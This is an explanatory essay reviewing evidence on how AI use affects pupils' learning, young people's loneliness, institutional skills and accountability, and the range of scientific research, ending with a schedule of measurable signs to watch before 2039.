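The best-known trial took place in autumn 2023 at a large Turkish high school. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty mathematics classes, and chance decided which classes got AI. There were four 90-minute sessions, each in three parts:

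1. A teacher revised a topic and worked through examples on the board.
2. Pupils practised on their own. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. A third group had GPT Tutor, which had the teachers' solutions and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.
3. Everyone sat a closed-book exam, with problems very similar to the practice ones.

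The figures below add the estimated effect of each tool to the average score of the classes without AI:

| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and made no detectable difference to exam scores. A school that judged the tools by practice scores would have chosen either one over the textbook, even though the exam followed in the same session. Pupils who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better.

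Pupils' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" It answered correctly only 51 per cent of the time, but its mistakes don't seem to explain most of the harm. Bastani and colleagues found that pupils did not do clearly worse in the exam on the types of problem that GPT Base had most often reasoned about wrongly. The researchers think pupils used it as a "crutch" and skipped the practice. If so, today's far more accurate models would not remove the problem, and might make copying more tempting.

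The trial is limited evidence of lasting harm. The sessions covered about 15 per cent of a term's mathematics, and students took each exam straight after the practice. The loss was about 0.2 standard deviations, and nobody tested whether it lasted a month.

### Trials that found gains

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of 2026, which found that AI helped students learn. The trial included 55 classes and 7,200 students, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics. Each instructor designed AI tools for their own class, such as practice tutors, coaches that asked questions and simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools at once or wait a term. On exams without AI, students in the classes that started at once scored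 0.32 standard deviations higher than those in the waiting classes, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 62nd percentile.

The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59, so the true gain could be very small. The interval is wide despite the thousands of students because the researchers assigned whole classes, and the exam analysis included only 44 terms of teaching from the experiment itself. The instructors also redesigned their courses, which might have helped even without AI. Few classes ran a second or third time with the tools, so Li and colleagues could not tell whether later students would gain as much.

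Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On tests taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use ordinary ChatGPT for the task scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others straight afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, though chance could explain the later gain. The researchers estimate that roughly a fifth of the earlier gain may come from cheating, since more students in the AI group broke the rules on the first test. Nobody broke them in the second session.

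Students who had ChatGPT write their essay got much higher marks for it, but they had no advantage when they wrote without AI a week later. This comparison is weak on its own because fewer than ten students used ChatGPT only in this way, and they chose to do so. Experiments that steer students towards one kind of use are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, and in four of them, steering students towards using AI as a tutor raised later test scores.

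They also pooled 14 other randomised trials and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on tests without AI, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Nine of the 14 trials studied university or medical students. Besides the Turkish trial, those on schoolchildren included three with mixed results:

- In Nigeria, 759 secondary pupils were in a trial of after-school English lessons with a chatbot and a teacher. Those who got the lessons did 0.21 standard deviations better on the school's regular end-of-term exam. Some of this may be due to the extra lessons and not the chatbot.
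- In a Chinese high school, five weeks of AI feedback on physics homework had small effects that chance could explain.
- Among 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 who were learning to program, those with AI did 1.67 standard deviations better while they had it. On a test without it straight afterwards, they did no better than the others.

*StudentBench* (2026), a two-month study, found AI and human tutors equally good at preparing people for the GRE, an entrance test for graduate study. It counted them as equally good if their results were within 0.25 standard deviations. That margin is wider than the average gain in the 14 trials, so one kind of tutor could still be meaningfully better.

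Trials also tend to test AI under supervision. Human tutors supervised the AI's sessions in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* points out that while researchers have been carefully designing such pilots, AI has spread rapidly through society without them.

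### Thirty months in a Chinese county

Strömberg and colleagues studied this unsupervised use among 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12, about 90 per cent of the secondary pupils in one county in central China. The local education office supplied their homework marks and exam results. In a June 2025 survey, about 80 per cent of the pupils said they had started using AI and reported when. The researchers grouped these pupils by the month they started and compared the change in each group's results with the change among pupils who never started.

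| Measure | Change after starting to use AI | Time to reach the full change |
|---|---|---|
| Homework marks | Up 18% | About 6 months |
| Time per homework assignment | 64 minutes to about 45 | About 6 months |
| Monthly exams | Down 20% | About 6 months |
| College entrance exam | Down 18% | About 2 years |
| High-school entrance exam | Down 24% | About 2 years |

The entrance exams cover several years of work, so pupils who had just started using AI could still draw on what they had learned before. The average loss on these exams in June 2025 was only about 7 per cent across all AI users, many of them recent, so a short study would have missed most of the effect.

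Pupils chose whether to use AI, so the study can't establish cause as firmly as a randomised trial. Before the users started, their marks were almost identical to non-users' marks and moved in parallel with them, which is the study's strongest evidence of cause. Illness or loss of interest might lead a pupil both to start using AI and to get worse marks, but only five pupils without AI saw their marks fall by 20 per cent or more within six months.

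The size of the effect is harder to believe than its direction. At 1.4 standard deviations on the monthly exams, it is about seven times the loss in the Turkish trial. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging over many subjects narrows the spread of pupils' scores, which makes the effect look larger in standard deviations. They say the usual measure gives an effect about half that size, which is still very large. Pupils reported afterwards when they had started using AI. Teachers told them to check when they had registered, but some may have dated their AI use to the time their marks fell. The two-year figures depend on pupils who started by mid-2023, when few used AI and the chatbots were much weaker.

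About 81 per cent of AI users finished their homework faster than the quickest pupils without AI, which suggests that they copied the answers. These pupils accounted for most of the loss. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well in exams. This could explain why the trials look better, since Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same time to study, while the Chinese pupils could stop as soon as they finished their homework.

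The effect of five months' use also shrank, from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to 16 per cent by June 2025, even among the same early users. Pupils or teachers seem to have adapted. Monthly exams give them frequent feedback, but there is no such feedback for skills that matter only in adult life.

### Friendship and loneliness

Evidence on AI and friendship is weaker. Gallup, working with a laboratory at Boston Children's Hospital, surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68 per cent had asked AI for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93 per cent of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

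The link could arise even if AI companions had no effect on loneliness. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 young people are already lonely, and that half of them try an AI companion, compared with a quarter of the other 700. Then 150 of the 325 users (46 per cent) would be lonely, compared with 150 of the 675 non-users (22 per cent). A single survey can't distinguish this from a case in which AI makes people lonely. The companions could even be helping, if the lonely users would have felt worse without them. Other circumstances could also cause both loneliness and AI use. In the same survey, young people without a trusted adult outside the family were more likely to have no friendships of any kind, and they might be both lonelier and more interested in a chatbot. The researchers said that they could not determine the cause.

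A trial can give stronger evidence about cause by assigning people to different kinds of use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and MIT asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned whether participants typed or spoke to it, and whether they talked about personal matters. Those who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so the trial can't establish that heavier use caused these differences. It also had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot. Even a perfect four-week trial on adults would provide little evidence about how a child is affected by talking to a chatbot from the age of five.

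The people in Gallup's survey were about 11 to 18 when ChatGPT appeared, so none of them had used it in early childhood. To study the effects of early use, researchers need to measure the same children repeatedly, ideally from before they start using AI. The Chinese pupils already form a school cohort with a record of AI use. By continuing to follow them, researchers could track those in grade 7 in 2025 through the college entrance exam in 2030 and to age 30 in about 2042. In Britain, researchers plan to follow more than 30,000 children born in 2026, who will reach 18 in 2044. This study, Generation New Era, will help show the effects of early use if its questionnaires include detailed questions about AI. Existing cohort studies can add such questions sooner.

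### Institutions that need fewer people

An institution can work smoothly for years while people gradually lose the ability to change it. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that ordinary, incremental progress in AI could end this way across the economy, culture and government, and could even lead to an existential catastrophe. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. AI does a growing share of work more cheaply than people do, and organisations that hold back lose ground to those that don't.
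2. Institutions depend less on people's work, taxes and cooperation.
3. People therefore have less influence over them. Clerks can refuse to carry out an unjust order, and workers can strike, but only while somebody needs them.
4. Those who gain influence in one area use it in others. For example, a company that earns more from AI can spend more on lobbying against rules for AI.

A government that depends on income tax has a practical reason to keep its people healthy and educated. If its revenue came from taxing automated companies instead, it would do so only out of goodwill or because voters insisted. This shift doesn't require a power-seeking AI, and each step could look like an improvement when it happens. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which people lose their jobs and can no longer afford basic needs.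 Because no single event causes the disaster, much of the protection would, according to the paper, come from managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. There are good reasons to question this assumption. People without wages buy less, which would reduce the income that pays for new AI systems, and voters who lose their jobs may elect a government that restricts AI. These reactions could stop the process early, although they could also cause harm. People can also use AI to hold institutions to account, for example by checking a benefit decision against the law in minutes. Each step that Kulveit and colleagues describe is plausible, but nobody has shown how strongly one leads to the next.

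Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors' skills at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths in 28 per cent of patients in the three months before it was introduced and 22 per cent in the three months after. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI, but the study compared different patients at different times, so the drop may have other causes.

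Other results on skills are mixed. Contractor and Reyes describe a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* found that software developers who used AI while learning a new programming tool did substantially worse on a test without AI. The blogger jenniferplusplus objects in *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* that the two groups worked under conditions too different for a fair comparison. Customer-support agents, however, appear to have learned from working with AI.

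Hao and colleagues found that research teams using AI had 31 per cent fewer junior scientists than other teams (1.99 on average, compared with 2.89) and 11 per cent fewer established ones. The reason may be that small teams are more likely to use AI. But if AI does replace beginners, the institution saves money immediately but doesn't find out until years later that it has trained too few experts.

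Accountability is harder to measure. Judging from the Robodebt scheme, it would help to track how many people challenge automated decisions, how often they win, and how long the institution then takes to change its rule. Staff opinions are a poor substitute for these figures. In a study cited by Contractor and Reyes, AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers by 19 per cent, yet the programmers believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster.

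### More papers, on fewer topics

Hao and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They measured the range of topics in three steps:

1. They trained a language model to recognise from a paper's title and abstract whether the research used AI. They checked it against experts' judgements, and it scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 means no missed papers and no false alarms.
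2. Another model turned each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, in which papers on similar topics lie close together.
3. They drew random batches of AI papers and of other papers in the same field, and measured how widely each batch spread.

Hao and colleagues identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project after an expected 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 for the others. But the AI papers covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics, and later papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22 per cent less often. Hao and colleagues think AI draws researchers to subjects that already have plenty of data.

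The benefits may partly reflect who uses AI. Ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories probably adopt new tools sooner and would have published more anyway. The advantage remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish the cause. Papers and citations are also only early measures of scientific progress, and both can triple without the scientist discovering anything important.

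The evidence of harm has similar weaknesses. The abstract says that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics studied, but the study compared AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. AI papers could cover a narrower range than others and still add topics to science as a whole. Their abstracts also share terms such as "neural network", so the model may place them closer together even when their subjects differ. Papers that build on a single AI paper cover a range 3.46 per cent wider than those that build on other papers. The most common AI methods in the data were older statistical and image-recognition techniques. The results for the chatbot era point the same way but are preliminary.

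A narrower range of research topics would matter because different research directions serve as parallel trials. When many scientists work on the same few questions, they make faster progress on them but are less likely to discover that a neglected question was better.

The gains from AI in science also appear sooner than the losses. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was shown to be accurate in 2020, and its makers won a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. Scientists could see its value quickly because they could compare its predictions with shapes they had already measured. In mathematics, which Hao and colleagues left out, a computer can check some AI results at once. Losses can take much longer to notice. A key paper on the messenger RNA later used in Covid vaccines came out in 2005, 15 years before the first of those vaccines. If AI had drawn the researchers to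 a subject with more data, nobody in 2010 would have noticed the loss. Science may therefore look healthier in the early years of AI than it later turns out to be, because people can count the discoveries made with AI but not the ones its users would otherwise have made.

Fewer training places would also take years to have an effect. If scientists take 8.7 years to go from their first paper to leading their first project, those who miss their start in 2026 would otherwise have led projects from about 2035, and the results would have come later still.

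### Corrections before a five-year-old grows up

A child who is five at the end of 2026 will be 18 in 2039, which leaves 13 years. The table uses the same division as the one for the school system at the start. The times are rough assumptions, except for the two-year wait for entrance exams, which comes from the Chinese study.

| Sign to watch | Wait | Analysis and redesign | Full cycles by 2039 |
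|---|---|---|---|
| Exams without AI after a term of use | 6 months | 6 months | 13 |
| Entrance exams after two years of use | 2 years | 1 year | 4 |
| Loneliness and friendships in the same children, year by year | 1 year | 1 year | 6 |
| Staff's skill when they work without AI | 1 year | 1 year | 6 |
| Successful appeals, and rules changed because of them | 2 years | 1 year | 4 |
| Range of topics in new research | 3 years | 1 year | 3 |
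| Discoveries from today's research choices | 15 years | 2 years | 0 |
| The child's own work and relationships at thirty | 25 years | 2 years | 0 |

The exam without AI is the best of these signs for learning, since homework and practice marks were misleading in both Turkey and China. It can still miss slower effects, as children in Tennessee's pre-kindergarten programme were ahead after a year but behind by the age of 12. For friendship, a useful sign would be a change in loneliness after a child starts or stops using an AI companion, especially if the companions were assigned at random. For institutions, a hospital could have its doctors do some examinations without AI each year, and a benefits office could have staff decide a random sample of cases by hand. Either would reveal a loss of skill while people who remember the old way still work there. In science, a funding agency could give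 some grants by lottery to questions with little data and compare the results with those of its usual choices, though this would take many years.

Developers may also replace an AI tutor several times during these cycles. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes quick randomised trials led by teachers, so that evidence can keep up with changes to the product. Its example is an AI tutor for science exams at 16. Such trials could bring the number of exam cycles close to the 13 in the table. If schools also record which version each child used and for how long, researchers in 2051 will be able to look for effects on adult life.
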